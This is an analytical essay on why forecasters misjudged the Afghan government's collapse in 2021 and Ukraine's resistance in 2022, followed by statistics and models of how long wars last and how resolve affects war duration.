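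Some of these forecasts came true as worded. The government fell by the end of the year, as the CIA had said in May, and within the six months in Canada's forecast. The clear failures were Khalilzad's and Biden's statements, the DIA's memo on Kabul and the claim that a takeover was at least 18 months away. The estimates worded with "could" gave no probability, so nobody can give them a Brier score. The estimates also started from different dates. "Six months after the withdrawal" meant early 2022 at the soonest, because the last American troops were not due to leave until late summer.

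Apart from the CIA's forecast in May, the American estimates grew steadily shorter but were still too long. A forecaster who gives new evidence its full weight should revise upwards about as often as downwards. The table combines estimates from several agencies, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if analysts kept treating each Taliban advance as a setback within a long war.

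### From outposts to the palace

The Taliban began with small bases. In May 2021 they overran six in Baghlan province, where at least 200 soldiers surrendered. Another 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private negotiations. By 19 June the Taliban controlled 134 of the country's 407 districts and were contesting 178 more. The Americans left Bagram, their main air base, at the start of July. Afghan officers said the Americans had left at night without telling the base's new commander, though the Pentagon said senior Afghans knew.

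The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. Within ten days the Taliban held 33 of the 34 provinces, including northern ones that had resisted them hardest in the 1990s. President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, and the Taliban entered his palace the same day. By then six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The corps in Helmand kept fighting for two more days until it received an order to stop.

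### What the estimates counted, and what they missed

On paper, the government's forces looked much stronger than the Taliban. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on them and supplied 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft. On 4 August, eleven days before the government fell, Business Recorder's *How do the Afghan forces and the Taliban compare?* (2021) put their total strength at 307,000 and cited Schroden's estimate that about 180,000 were available to fight on any given day. Analysts and officials told its reporters that a Taliban victory was far from guaranteed.

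Some of the 307,000 were "ghost soldiers", names on the payroll whose salaries other people collected. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that ghosts made up at least 80% of the force. Former officers disputed this because a biometric pay system had enrolled 97% of defence ministry personnel by June 2021. When SIGAR audited 175,195 of the system's records, it found 7,100 duplicate and 1,009 invalid identity numbers, less than 5% of the total. But an audit of records does not show who turned up for duty, and the pandemic had stopped Americans from checking in person. The problem was probably worse in the police. A former interior minister could find only 6,000 of the 17,000 local police on the rolls, and one official reportedly learned shortly before the collapse that Kandahar city had 700 police officers, not 14,000. SIGAR concluded that nobody knows the force's true strength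 in its last months.

The Afghan soldiers who did exist often lacked pay, food or ammunition. At Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, a resident said that after a week's siege the soldiers were drinking rainwater, and that they held out for an hour and a half. Many bases relied on resupply by air, but the Americans had replaced Soviet-designed helicopters, which Afghans could largely maintain, with Black Hawks, which they could not. The switch delayed the air force's self-sufficiency until 2030 at the earliest. Three-quarters of its American-funded maintenance contractors left between April and June 2021. Sami Sadat, a former general, told SIGAR, the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months. American air strikes had already fallen to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of those came before the Doha agreement.

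The forecasters also had little information about morale. American assessments of the Afghan forces mostly tracked inputs and outputs. Officials changed their assessment method five times during the surge, but none of the methods measured will to fight. SIGAR concluded that this omission led the military and the intelligence agencies to overestimate how long the Afghan army would last. American intelligence began a wider review of how it judges will to fight only after it had also misjudged Ukraine.

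The Doha agreement changed what Afghan soldiers expected. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, told a House committee that its "really pernicious effect" was mostly psychological, because it fixed the date when help would end (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Sadat said the average soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to offers. Parts of the agreement were secret, so Taliban negotiators could tell garrisons that the Americans had already promised the district to the Taliban.

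Ghani made the opposite mistake and overestimated American resolve. He and his circle thought the United States had invested too much to leave. American forces had returned to save Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, and a security agreement ran until at least 2024. His government also expected Biden to drop Trump's deal, so it lost more than a year it could have used to plan for the withdrawal.

The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to help SIGAR's inquiry, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame one another or Washington. The interim version of 2022 called the withdrawal of troops and contractors the "single most important factor", according to VOA. The final version describes six short-term causes working together, with the withdrawal decision first. The final version seems the safer reading, because the same witnesses also describe corruption,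 unpaid wages and Ghani's constant changes of commanders.

### Why one surrender led to the next

A soldier on an isolated base has to guess whether the next base will hold. If it does, reinforcements may get through, but if it surrenders, the Taliban can concentrate their forces on his base.

Suppose the Taliban offer a garrison safe passage, and accepting is worth 0 to its commander. Fighting is worth +1 if the neighbouring garrisons also fight, because the line holds, and −4 if they give up, because the Taliban overrun the base. If the commander thinks the neighbours will fight with probability p, fighting is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is above 0 only if p is more than 80%. Now suppose American aircraft can protect an abandoned garrison well enough to cut its loss from −4 to −1. Fighting is then worth 2p − 1, and p need only exceed 50%. A commander who thinks his neighbours are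 70% likely to fight will therefore fight with the aircraft and surrender without them, even if his men and their weapons are the same.

Without the aircraft, the commanders' expectations of one another can be self-fulfilling. They all fight if each thinks the others are 90% likely to fight, and they all surrender if each thinks the chance is 60%.

Garrisons also differ in how many others must be fighting before they will fight. In a simple example, ten garrisons stand along a road. The first will fight whatever the others do, the second if at least one other does, the third if at least two others do, and so on to the tenth, which needs all nine others. At the start all ten fight. Then the Taliban pay the first commander to leave. The tenth garrison now has only eight others fighting, so it surrenders. The ninth needs eight and has seven, so it surrenders too. This continues until the second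 garrison is alone and gives up, and the Taliban have taken all ten positions with one bribe.

On another road, each of the ten garrisons needs five others to hold. If four surrender, the remaining six will hold because each still has five others, but a fifth surrender brings down the rest. These garrisons need slightly more support on average than those on the first road (5 others against 4.5), yet their line can survive four surrenders, while the first cannot survive one. An analyst who measured average morale would have judged the first road slightly safer. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used similar arithmetic in 1978 to explain why two crowds of similar people can behave differently.

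Witnesses said the Taliban telephoned commanders directly or sent village elders to tell them that no help was coming. One Wardak police chief received more than ten such calls before he surrendered. In Laghman, after ten days of talks over seven outposts, at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons in return for safe passage. Some outpost commanders refused to talk to the elders. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid police would accept money to go home, and that nearby soldiers would then assume the police had made a deal and run as well. An Afghan squadron commander reached Kabul on 14 August ready to defend it with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots. The commander said that when Ghani fled the next day, everyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan.

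Soldiers' expectations that other units would surrender only partly caused the collapse. A garrison with no water or bullets may have to surrender whatever it expects nearby garrisons to do, and SIGAR describes units that fought to the last man. But shortages in scattered bases cannot easily explain why most of the provincial capitals fell within ten days. The Taliban had collapsed quickly in a similar way in 2001, when many of their fighters switched sides or went home once American-backed militias began to win.

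This makes the date of a collapse hard to forecast even for someone who understands the danger. Suppose the government has a 40% chance of collapsing within two months and a 60% chance of steadying itself and lasting three years. The average survival time is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 36, or about 22 months, but the government is unlikely to fall around then. A forecast of "about two years" would hide the 40% chance of collapse within two months, the risk that mattered most to anyone planning an evacuation.

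### Who came closer, and the officials' defence

In an analysis published in January 2021, Schroden assessed whether the Afghan government's forces or the Taliban would be stronger without American troops. The usual comparison was 352,000 Afghan soldiers and police against 60,000 Taliban. He took out unfilled posts, support staff and absentees, and estimated that about 96,000 soldiers faced the Taliban's 60,000 core fighters. The police roughly matched the Taliban's local militias. He then compared money and equipment, foreign support, strategy and cohesion. He judged that the Taliban had a slight advantage, which would grow at an increasing rate as the government's aircraft wore out and its weakly committed units lost hope of winning.

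His reasoning about aircraft and cohesion was right, but he gave no date, and his troop numbers still relied on the biometric payroll. That same month a writer for ClearanceJobs (2021) argued that the government's forces would eventually win a long and bloody war.

Milley told the Senate that he had also warned, in autumn 2020, that a rushed withdrawal could cause a general collapse. In July 2021, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, intelligence agencies predicted that the fall of cities could set off a rapid cascade. An analysis for Congress also correctly predicted that the Taliban would take border crossings first, then provincial capitals and the north, and finally Kabul. But the intelligence agencies gave none of their warnings "high confidence", and a week before Kabul fell their overall view was that a takeover was not yet inevitable.

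Washington had reason to prepare for a collapse within weeks of the US departure, although officials later argued that nobody could have known. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told the senators that the army's disappearance "took us all by surprise". Milley said that estimates of a rapid collapse had ranged from weeks to years after the departure, and that nothing he saw pointed to one in 11 days, CBS News reported. No published forecast contradicts him on the 11 days, but a government needs to know how likely an early collapse is, even if nobody can predict the day.

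Many officials were thinking of South Vietnam's army, which lasted about two years after the American withdrawal. Optimists thought the Afghans might last nearly as long if American money continued. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that most assessments were about how well the Afghan forces would do in a fight with the Taliban, when for the most part they "never really fought". His remark fits many of the surrenders of August 2021, but it is too harsh on an army and police that lost tens of thousands of men during the war.

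A more accurate forecast might not have kept the troops in Afghanistan, since Biden also had to consider Trump's agreement with the Taliban and the prospect of renewed Taliban attacks on Americans, but it might have changed the timing of the evacuation. Austin said planners had drafted evacuation scenarios by late April, but the State Department worried that leaving too early would itself bring down the Afghan government. Officials who feared a collapse therefore had a reason to sound confident in public. Biden's statement that a Taliban takeover was "highly unlikely" may have been partly meant to keep Afghan soldiers at their posts.

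## Ukraine, 2022: the invasion was foreseen and the resistance was not

Six months after Kabul fell, American intelligence agencies were again estimating how long a friendly government would last, this time in Kyiv. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and had backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region since then. In late 2021 President Vladimir Putin massed troops along Ukraine's borders, and on 24 February 2022 he sent them in. They failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area after a few weeks.

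The intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Putin would invade but misjudged what would happen next. Many outside experts had correctly judged that a war would badly damage Russia, but they had expected this to keep him from invading.

### Whether Russia would invade

The American government published much of what it knew, partly to deter Putin. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reports that intelligence officials called this sharing unprecedented in its breadth and speed. British agencies agreed with the American ones that Russia would invade, but the French and Germans doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, later explained that French intelligence services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought the Russians had other options.

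*Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of forecasts from late 2021 to the invasion, found that most experts thought the risks to Russia made an invasion unlikely. A report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, listed the risks to Putin and judged him "very unlikely to launch an invasion". Victor Mironenko, who headed the Ukrainian research centre at the Russian Academy of Sciences, expected Ukraine to become "another Afghanistan". Others stressed sanctions, isolation and the danger to Putin's hold on power. Russia did suffer heavy losses of life, money and reputation, and its government had plenty of information suggesting that it would. The survey attributes the failed forecasts to experts underestimating the regime's acceptance of risk and its misplaced certainty.

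Suppose a leader values a quick victory at +100, a long war at −100 and not invading at 0. An expert who gives quick victory a 30% chance values the war at 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40 and predicts peace. If advisers have persuaded the leader that the chance is 80%, he values the war at +60 and invades because of misplaced certainty. Another leader may accept that the chance is only 45%, which makes the war worth −10 on average, and invade anyway because he likes the gamble, which is called risk acceptance. In both cases, the expert could have listed the war's harms accurately and still wrongly predicted peace.

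The evidence for misplaced certainty is better. The survey cites research that found the Russian regime taking growing risks in its military operations from Georgia in 2008 onwards. But the trend peaks with the 2022 invasion, so part of the evidence is the event it is supposed to explain. The survey's researchers concede that there were few signs of either tendency beforehand. They had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely themselves, and many of the forecasters they surveyed had warned readers against too much confidence.

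By October 2021, American officials had detailed intelligence about Russian plans, so they didn't have to infer Putin's intentions from what he stood to lose by invading. They couldn't learn how hard Ukrainians would fight in the same way, because no document in Kyiv set that out.

### Three days for Kyiv

*The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien 2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, collects many of the published forecasts. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* relies on congressional sources for what General Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told lawmakers in closed briefings. The last row of the table is Senator King's recollection of what officials told him.

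| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2021 | CSIS commentary | Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" |
| 9 December 2021 | Analyst in The New York Times | Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes |
| 30 December 2021 | Financial Times, citing an analyst | Russia could overrun Ukraine's army in weeks |
| 29 January 2022 | The Economist | Russia could reach Kyiv perhaps as easily as the Americans reached Baghdad in 2003 |
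| 2–3 February 2022 | Milley | Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, at a cost of 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops killed |
| 10 February 2022 | Analyst on NBC News | The conflict could be "basically over in a day or so" |
| Before the invasion | US officials, as King recalled | Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks |

At a Senate hearing in May 2022, King cited his figures to General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), who did not dispute them. *Why US Intelligence Agencies Misjudged in the Ukraine and Afghan Wars*, Jeong's summary of New York Times reporting, gives the agencies' estimate of how long Kyiv would hold out as two days.

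Like the Afghan estimates, most of these forecasts used "could" without odds, so nobody can score them. Milley reportedly said that Kyiv "could" fall, while King remembered hearing that it "would". The briefings were secret, so outsiders cannot tell which word the officials used or whether they added a probability. But the forecasts were bolder than the comparison with Iraq justified, because American forces took about three weeks to capture Baghdad from an army that years of sanctions had weakened. Fox News reported that by early April Milley was telling Congress that the war in Ukraine could last "years".

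### What the CSIS report found

Cohen and O'Brien, who both study military history and strategy, examined 181 unclassified texts published between February 2015 and April 2022, mostly think-tank papers and articles in major media. They sorted the texts by what each said about Russia's forces, Ukraine's forces and the likely course of a war, and discussed the results at three workshops. They found a broad consensus, which they trace to 10 to 20 frequently quoted specialists on the Russian military.

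These specialists admired Russia's military doctrine, the reforms that followed its clumsy war in Georgia in 2008, and the combat experience its forces had gained in Syria, although few Russian ground troops had fought there. They almost never mentioned corruption in the Russian army and said little about its supply system, which largely failed in 2022.

Analysts often discussed Ukraine's corruption but rarely its army. Major think tanks had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's point of view, all of them shortly before it began. Ukraine had reorganised its army after a bloody defeat at Ilovaisk in 2014. By 2019 it had five new artillery brigades and more artillery than any country in Europe except Russia. The front line in the Donbas had barely moved since 2015. Analysts usually attributed this to Russian restraint, but Cohen and O'Brien think Ukrainian improvement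 was the main reason.

The analysts' comparison of troop numbers was also flawed, because it used each country's total forces. Russia had about 900,000 active troops and Ukraine 209,000. But one of the most detailed estimates, from late January 2022, put 150,000 to 175,000 Russians on the border, with at most 100,000 in the striking force. Ukraine's army alone had about 150,000. Schroden had adjusted for this in his Afghan analysis by leaving out soldiers who would not be in the fight.

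Cohen and O'Brien mainly fault analysts for overconfidence. Analysts gave timetables in hours and days and rarely qualified them. Some used the forecast to argue against sending weapons. An essay published by Foreign Policy and RAND in January 2022 said that any help Washington gave in the coming weeks would be "largely irrelevant" to the outcome.

The quotations support much of this charge, but the report doesn't count how many of the 181 texts predicted a quick Russian victory, so readers can't tell how common such confidence was. It also usually attributes quotations to "one analyst". Cohen and O'Brien recommend that outsiders record experts' forecasts and confront the experts with their mistakes, which would require names.

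### The replies

Some critics suspect that Cohen and O'Brien want to discredit people who oppose full support for Ukraine. Peter Rutland, a professor of government, reports this charge in *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024) but does not name the critics.

Both men have a stake, since they had already accused the specialists of failure in articles in 2022, before their report investigated the charge. The report also argues that Ukraine still lacked the weapons it needed to win. In an interview quoted in *Why The Experts Keep Getting The Ukraine War Wrong*, O'Brien called the specialists "a fraternity of failure". Their stake could have affected which passages they chose to quote, and readers cannot check this without a count, but it does not change what The Economist or RAND published.

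Rutland adds that Russia held at most 27% of Ukraine and still held 18% in October 2024, so historians would have called the war a Russian victory if it had ended then. That may be true, but it would not make the forecasters right. They had predicted that Ukraine would collapse within weeks, and the Russian army was still fighting for the Donbas two and a half years later.

*Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023), published a year before the CSIS report, is the fullest defence of the specialists and a reply to the 2022 articles. Renz argues that politicians and pundits created the image of a superb Russian army after the seizure of Crimea surprised them, while specialists urged caution. In 2014 Dmitry Gorenburg wrote that Crimea revealed nothing about Russia's ability to conduct complex operations, and in 2016 Tor Bukkvoll warned that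 overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. She adds that morale, corruption and leadership are hard to measure, that defence planners prefer worst cases, and that experts "did not routinely engage in predicting the future".

Renz is persuasive about the years after Crimea, but less so about the winter of 2021–22, when several specialists made predictions that proved wrong. Renz and the CSIS collection also partly describe different people. She counts as experts only those who know Russian, know the region and have a record of research on the subject, whereas the collection includes articles by journalists. She is right that war is unpredictable, but that counts against anyone who predicted that Ukraine's army would last only a few days.

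Other analysts blame the Russian plan. In a 2022 piece for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Chris Dougherty lists themes from a discussion with specialists on the Russian military. One was the "lunacy" of a plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises and had no single commander. The plan explains part of the surprise, but before the invasion analysts had counted its many lines of attack as a Russian advantage. Cohen and O'Brien reply that poor supply and exposed tank columns would have hurt Russia under any plan.

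It is also possible that the forecasters were just unlucky. Mark Cancian, in CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* (2022), calls the outcome "a near-run thing". He argues that Russia might have won if President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled, if its troops had secured the Hostomel airfield outside Kyiv in the first days, or if Western aid had been slower. Cohen and O'Brien answer that a column driving from Hostomel into a hostile, armed city might have done no better than the Russians did in Mariupol. Nobody can settle this from one war. Even if Cancian is right, forecasters should have given Ukraine somewhere near even odds, which would have been reason enough to send it more weapons.

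### An error about strength or about resolve

Some officials say that the agencies never doubted that Ukrainians were willing to fight, only that they were strong enough. If so, the agencies misjudged Ukraine's capability, and the forecast is not an example of misjudged resolve. In *Why the U.S. Was Wrong About Ukraine and the Afghan War* (The New York Times, 2022), Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the DIA, says that "no one doubted the will of the Ukrainians" and that analysts had compared the sizes of the armies. Representative Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, says in the same article that officials had told him Ukraine would fight. In the May hearing, as The Catalyst (2022) quotes it, Berrier agreed that the forecast was "grossly wrong" but said it was "not a question of will to fight" and that the agencies had misjudged Ukraine's capacity to face so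 large a force.

Other evidence fits this account. The Intercept (2022) reported that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, admitted in March 2022 that the agencies had done poorly at predicting the Russian army's difficulties. Milley's casualty figures also imply hard fighting, because an army about to run away would be unlikely to have fifteen thousand soldiers killed, about a tenth of Ukraine's force.

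But in March Berrier had told senators that he had thought the Ukrainians less ready than they should be, and "therefore, I questioned their will to fight" (Merchant and Lee, 2022, *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion*). In May he explained that this had been his own view and that the agencies as a whole had never judged Ukrainians unwilling to fight. The two statements are compatible, but the head of the Pentagon's main intelligence agency had still doubted Ukrainian resolve. He had judged it by readiness, much as the respondents in Kertzer's experiments judged resolve by capabilities. Readiness was a particularly poor clue here because Zelensky's government played down the danger until shortly before the invasion, partly to prevent panic and protect the economy.

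Officials also doubted Zelensky himself. Merchant and Lee report that in a private briefing weeks before the invasion, someone asked whether he was a Churchill or a Ghani. One American official told them that Zelensky was thought never to have faced a crisis on that scale.

Published experts disagreed about how ordinary Ukrainians would respond to an invasion. One wrote that Ukrainian units would "no doubt fight bravely" and lose. Another argued that an insurgency would probably fail because Russian and Ukrainian cultures were so similar. A third, on a podcast ten days before the invasion, imagined people in some regions deciding that they could live with Russian rule for a while.

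The three-day forecast included a judgement about resolve. Kyiv has about three million people, and Russia had spread its roughly 200,000 troops over several fronts. Mariupol, a much smaller city, held out for nearly three months. Russia could have taken Kyiv in three days only if the government fled or gave up, as Ghani's had. So the officials' defence is about half right. The bigger mistake was about capability, especially Russia's, but the forecast was also wrong about Ukraine's resolve.

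In a war that lasts more than a few days, resolve also affects capability. Brian Jenkins argues in RAND's *The Will to Fight, Lessons from Ukraine* (2022) that Ukraine would have received little material support if Zelensky had fled. Part of Ukraine's strength in the summer of 2022 therefore came from its refusal to give up in February. King believed that Washington would have sent more help earlier if it had expected Ukraine to hold, so the forecast itself may have weakened Ukraine. Renz notes that King's claim is hard to verify, and Rutland adds that advanced weapons were also held back for fear that Russia would capture them.

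### Who came closer

CNN reported in May 2022 that the State Department's small Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) had judged Ukraine's ability to resist more accurately than the other U.S. intelligence agencies but had failed to change their minds. INR expected the Ukrainians to put up a spirited fight and keep the Russians out of Kyiv. It had also dissented correctly in October 1964, about how Hanoi would respond to bombing. Brett Holmgren, who headed the bureau in 2022, has said that it was not the only dissenter on Ukraine.

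INR probably relied partly on opinion polls. It conducts the vast majority of the American government's polling abroad, according to ClearanceJobs, and Merchant and Lee report that American intelligence had seen private polling suggesting strong Ukrainian support for resistance. Neither source links INR's forecast to these polls, so the connection is an inference.

Prewar polls were mixed. Cancian cites surveys in which 40% of Ukrainians said they would not defend the country and only 31% approved of Zelensky. An analyst could have read the first figure as a sign of weakness, but in a country of about 40 million, even one person in fifty willing to fight would be 800,000 people. Zelensky's rating reflected peacetime opinion of his government, which was a poor guide to how people would respond to an invader.

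INR was also right to doubt that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons programme before the 2003 war. Three well-known successes in sixty years are impressive, but nobody seems to have published a list of all its dissents. A bureau that disagreed often would be right sometimes, and people would remember those occasions.

Some of the better forecasters had spent time with the Ukrainian army. Cohen and O'Brien found that retired officers who had trained Ukrainians after 2014 were among the most optimistic about Ukraine's chances. In his foreword to their report, the historian Hew Strachan says that British trainers' reports were filed separately as diplomatic work and never reached the people assessing the coming war. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* makes a similar complaint about the United States. American officials had worked with Ukrainian units and had no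 access to Russian ones, yet the experts wrote more confidently about the Russians.

### Moscow's forecast

The Bush Institute's *Never Underestimate Ukrainians* points out that Putin, his generals and his intelligence services also expected a quick victory. By October 2021, American officials had concluded that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, and Milley later gave Congress the same figure. If the American estimate was based partly on the Russian one, the two were not independent, and their agreement should not have reassured anyone.

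Cancian argues that Putin's decision was a rational gamble on five assumptions, each with some support in prewar data: Ukraine was divided, Zelensky was weak, Russia's army was good, Ukraine's was poor, and Western aid would be slow. Each assumption was plausible, but a victory within days needed most of them to hold at once. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

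At least one Russian foresaw the trouble without needing secret intelligence. On 3 February 2022, the day of Milley's second briefing, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok published an article questioning whether victory would be easy, according to RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?* Officials who have since defected say subordinates told Putin's circle what it wanted to hear. Russia had also left large reserves in Western institutions, which promptly froze them. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* treats his surprise as probably genuine, and a government that expected the freeze would surely have moved the money.

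### Waiting for Russia to break

Western forecasters also underestimated Russia's resolve. Before the invasion, two analysts at the American Security Project, another think tank, wrote that sanctions, a long war and mounting casualties "could spell endless turmoil" for Putin. By autumn 2022, Strachan recalls, people were hoping that Putin was fatally ill or that Russians would revolt as they had in 1905 and 1917. Just before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which gained little ground, Milley said that the Russians "lack will", and the retired general David Petraeus suggested that their resolve could "crumble" under drone attacks on Moscow. Both remarks appear in New Kontinent's *Explaining The Failure To Properly Assess Russia*, a strongly partisan article.

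By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. The deaths were an enormous loss but came to less than 0.1% of Russia's population, compared with 1.4% for Japan by the time it surrendered. Share of population is a crude guide to the losses a government will tolerate, as the Vietnamese case showed, but the low figure should have made forecasters slower to predict a Russian collapse.

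Experts who thought the damage to Russia would keep Putin from invading Ukraine overestimated how much that damage mattered to him. Those who then expected losses to make him stop made the same mistake.

Experts also stayed confident. Rutland cites a January 2023 Foreign Affairs poll of 73 of them on whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, so they could not all be right, yet 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

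### The review of how agencies assess will to fight

In May 2022 Haines told senators that the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views, would review how the agencies assess both "will to fight" and "capacity to fight". She called both hard to analyse and said officials were looking at different methods. The Senate Intelligence Committee had also asked her office how the agencies assessed Ukraine and Afghanistan, but Merchant and Lee report that the review had begun before the committee's letter arrived. The Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight* describes a working group under the council.

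The council does not appear to have published any findings. The closest thing to a public result is in *Ukraine's Will to Fight*, a thesis that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has released. According to the thesis, the DIA developed an analytic framework for will to fight in 2023, based mainly on RAND's 2018 study. The thesis applies four of the framework's factors to Ukraine in 2014 and 2022: government cohesion, popular support, help from allies, and military training.

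A checklist like this would at least have made analysts consider Ukraine as well as Russia, but it might not have produced a better forecast. In January 2022 Ukraine had an unpopular president, polls on popular support conflicted, and several allies doubted that their weapons would arrive in time to matter. Only the fourth factor, eight years of training and combat in the Donbas, clearly suggested a long defence, and analysts would still have had to weigh it against the other three. Nobody seems to have published a test of the framework on a war whose outcome was still unknown.

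## How long wars last, and how well experts have predicted it

An analyst who cannot measure an opponent's will to fight can still look at how long earlier wars lasted. The usual source is the Correlates of War, an academic list of wars since the early nineteenth century. According to freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), the median war between states on that list from 1823 to 2003 lasted 139 days. The mean was higher, at 408 days, because a few wars went on for years. The shortest was the four-day war between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest was the main phase of the Vietnam War, at just over ten years.

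### The chance of an ending falls with a war's age

In records of past wars, the hazard rate, or the chance that an ongoing war will end in a given year, falls as the war goes on. It would rise if wars ended mainly through attrition, with losses pushing an opponent steadily towards its breaking point.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues fitted two curves to the lengths of 264 wars from 1946 to 2008 to estimate how steeply a war's chance of ending falls as it goes on. In the simpler curve, wars end at a rate of 0.57 a year in their first few years and 0.09 a year from the fifth year on. Read as yearly chances, these rates mean that 43 of every 100 new wars outlast their first year. A war that reaches its fifth year has a 91% chance of surviving each further year, so about half of those wars continue for more than seven years after that.

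All 264 were civil wars, fought between a government and rebels, sometimes with foreign armies involved. The estimates therefore apply better to Afghanistan after 2001 than to Ukraine or Iran. The researchers did not fit a curve like this to wars between states, which tend to be shorter. By their count, the longest war between states lasted 11 years, while the longest civil war has lasted at least 63.

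The 0.57 is an exponent in the formula, so it gives a civil war about a 43% chance of ending each year (1 − e^−0.57), not 57%. A 57% chance would mean that 82% of civil wars end within two years, and a 43% chance would mean 68%, but Clauset and colleagues report that only slightly more than half did. The later figure hardly changes when converted the same way, and half of the old wars still last more than seven further years. The fall in the yearly chance of ending is more certain than the exact numbers, because the team's second curve, which has no break at year five, also drops rapidly over the first few years.

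The chance that a war between states will end shows a similar fall, on a shorter timescale. CSIS's *How Does It End?*, published soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, used Uppsala Conflict Data Program data on such wars since 1946. It found that 26% ended in less than 30 days and another 25% in less than a year. About a third of the wars that outlasted the first month therefore ended in the next eleven, which is a little under 4% a month on average, compared with 26% in the first month.

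The blog post on the Correlates of War list applied the same idea to the war with Iran, which was 74 days old in mid-May 2026. About a third of the listed wars had ended by that age. The rest had a median total length of 261 days, so their median remaining time was 187 days, compared with 139 days for a war that has just begun.

| Chance that a war which has reached day 74 ends by then | Total length |
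|---|---|
| 10% | 95 days |
| 50% | 261 days |
| 80% | 1,141 days (about 3 years) |
| 90% | 1,752 days (nearly 5 years) |

The range is too wide to plan a budget around, but it is a better starting point than a single date. It implies a one-in-five chance that a war of this age will last more than three years.

The two lists differ on long wars. CSIS reports that interstate wars lasting more than a year went on to average over a decade. That is impossible on the other list, where the longest war lasted 11 years and the mean is 408 days. CSIS adds that its long wars came to consist of sporadic clashes, so it probably counts a lingering dispute with occasional fighting as one war.

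The Correlates of War, by contrast, makes some wars look too short for anyone interested in resolve. It dates the end of the American war against the Taliban government to December 2001 and the end of the war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq to May 2003, and it separately lists the insurgencies that followed. Two of the longest wars in American history therefore appear among the short ones, which makes the list's 139-day median a poor guide for an official estimating how long his own troops will be fighting.

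### Wars that harden and wars that were always hard

Two explanations fit the falling rate at which wars end. Wars may become harder to end as they go on, because leaders find it difficult to tell bereaved families that they stopped short of victory, and because armies and factories adapt to a long fight. Or wars may differ from the start, so that the easily settled ones end first and those still being fought are the ones that are harder to settle.

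Suppose 100 wars begin. In 60 of them the quarrel is easy to settle, and the chance of the war ending is 80% every year. In the other 40 it is 10% every year. During the first year 52 wars end. Of the 48 that remain, 13 end in the second year, or 28%. The share of remaining wars that end falls to 15% in the third year and 11% in the fourth. This overall rate has fallen by about four-fifths, although no single war has become harder to end. Attrition could even be making each war gradually more likely to end, and the overall rate would still fall if the wars differed enough.

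To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst needs to know how the wars differed when they began, as well as how long they lasted. In 1996 the political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam published a statistical model of the length of wars between states from 1816 to 1985. It took into account the two sides' strategies, the terrain, the balance of forces and the kinds of government involved. With these differences accounted for, a war's age no longer affected its chance of ending. That favours the second explanation, at least for wars between states. It also counts against the idea that attrition generally makes wars more likely to end as they go on.

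The evidence for civil wars is thinner. Clauset and colleagues compared the deaths in each year of a war with those in the year before and found that fighting was about as likely to intensify as to ease off. In 44% of the comparisons the number of deaths did not change, partly because their source often spread a war's total deaths evenly over several years. Civil wars that killed more than about 500 people a year tended to ease off. These results weigh against the idea that wars generally grow deadlier over time. But a war can become harder to settle without becoming deadlier, and yearly death counts would not show that.

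Advice to mediators depends on which explanation is right. CSIS concluded from its figures that the opening for diplomacy over Ukraine would shrink after 30 days, and it urged Washington to offer Moscow a way out through private channels. That reasoning was sound if wars become harder to end the longer they last. But if the wars that ended within a month were just easier to end, a mediator who reaches a hard war in its first week may do no better than one who arrives in its second year.

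Under either explanation, if an opponent is still fighting, that is evidence of its resolve. In the example above, hard wars made up 40% of all wars at the start and 75% of those still going a year later. Someone who watches an enemy fight on through a first year of heavy losses should therefore expect it to fight for longer than they first thought. American commanders in Vietnam drew the opposite conclusion and treated each year's enemy dead as progress towards a collapse.

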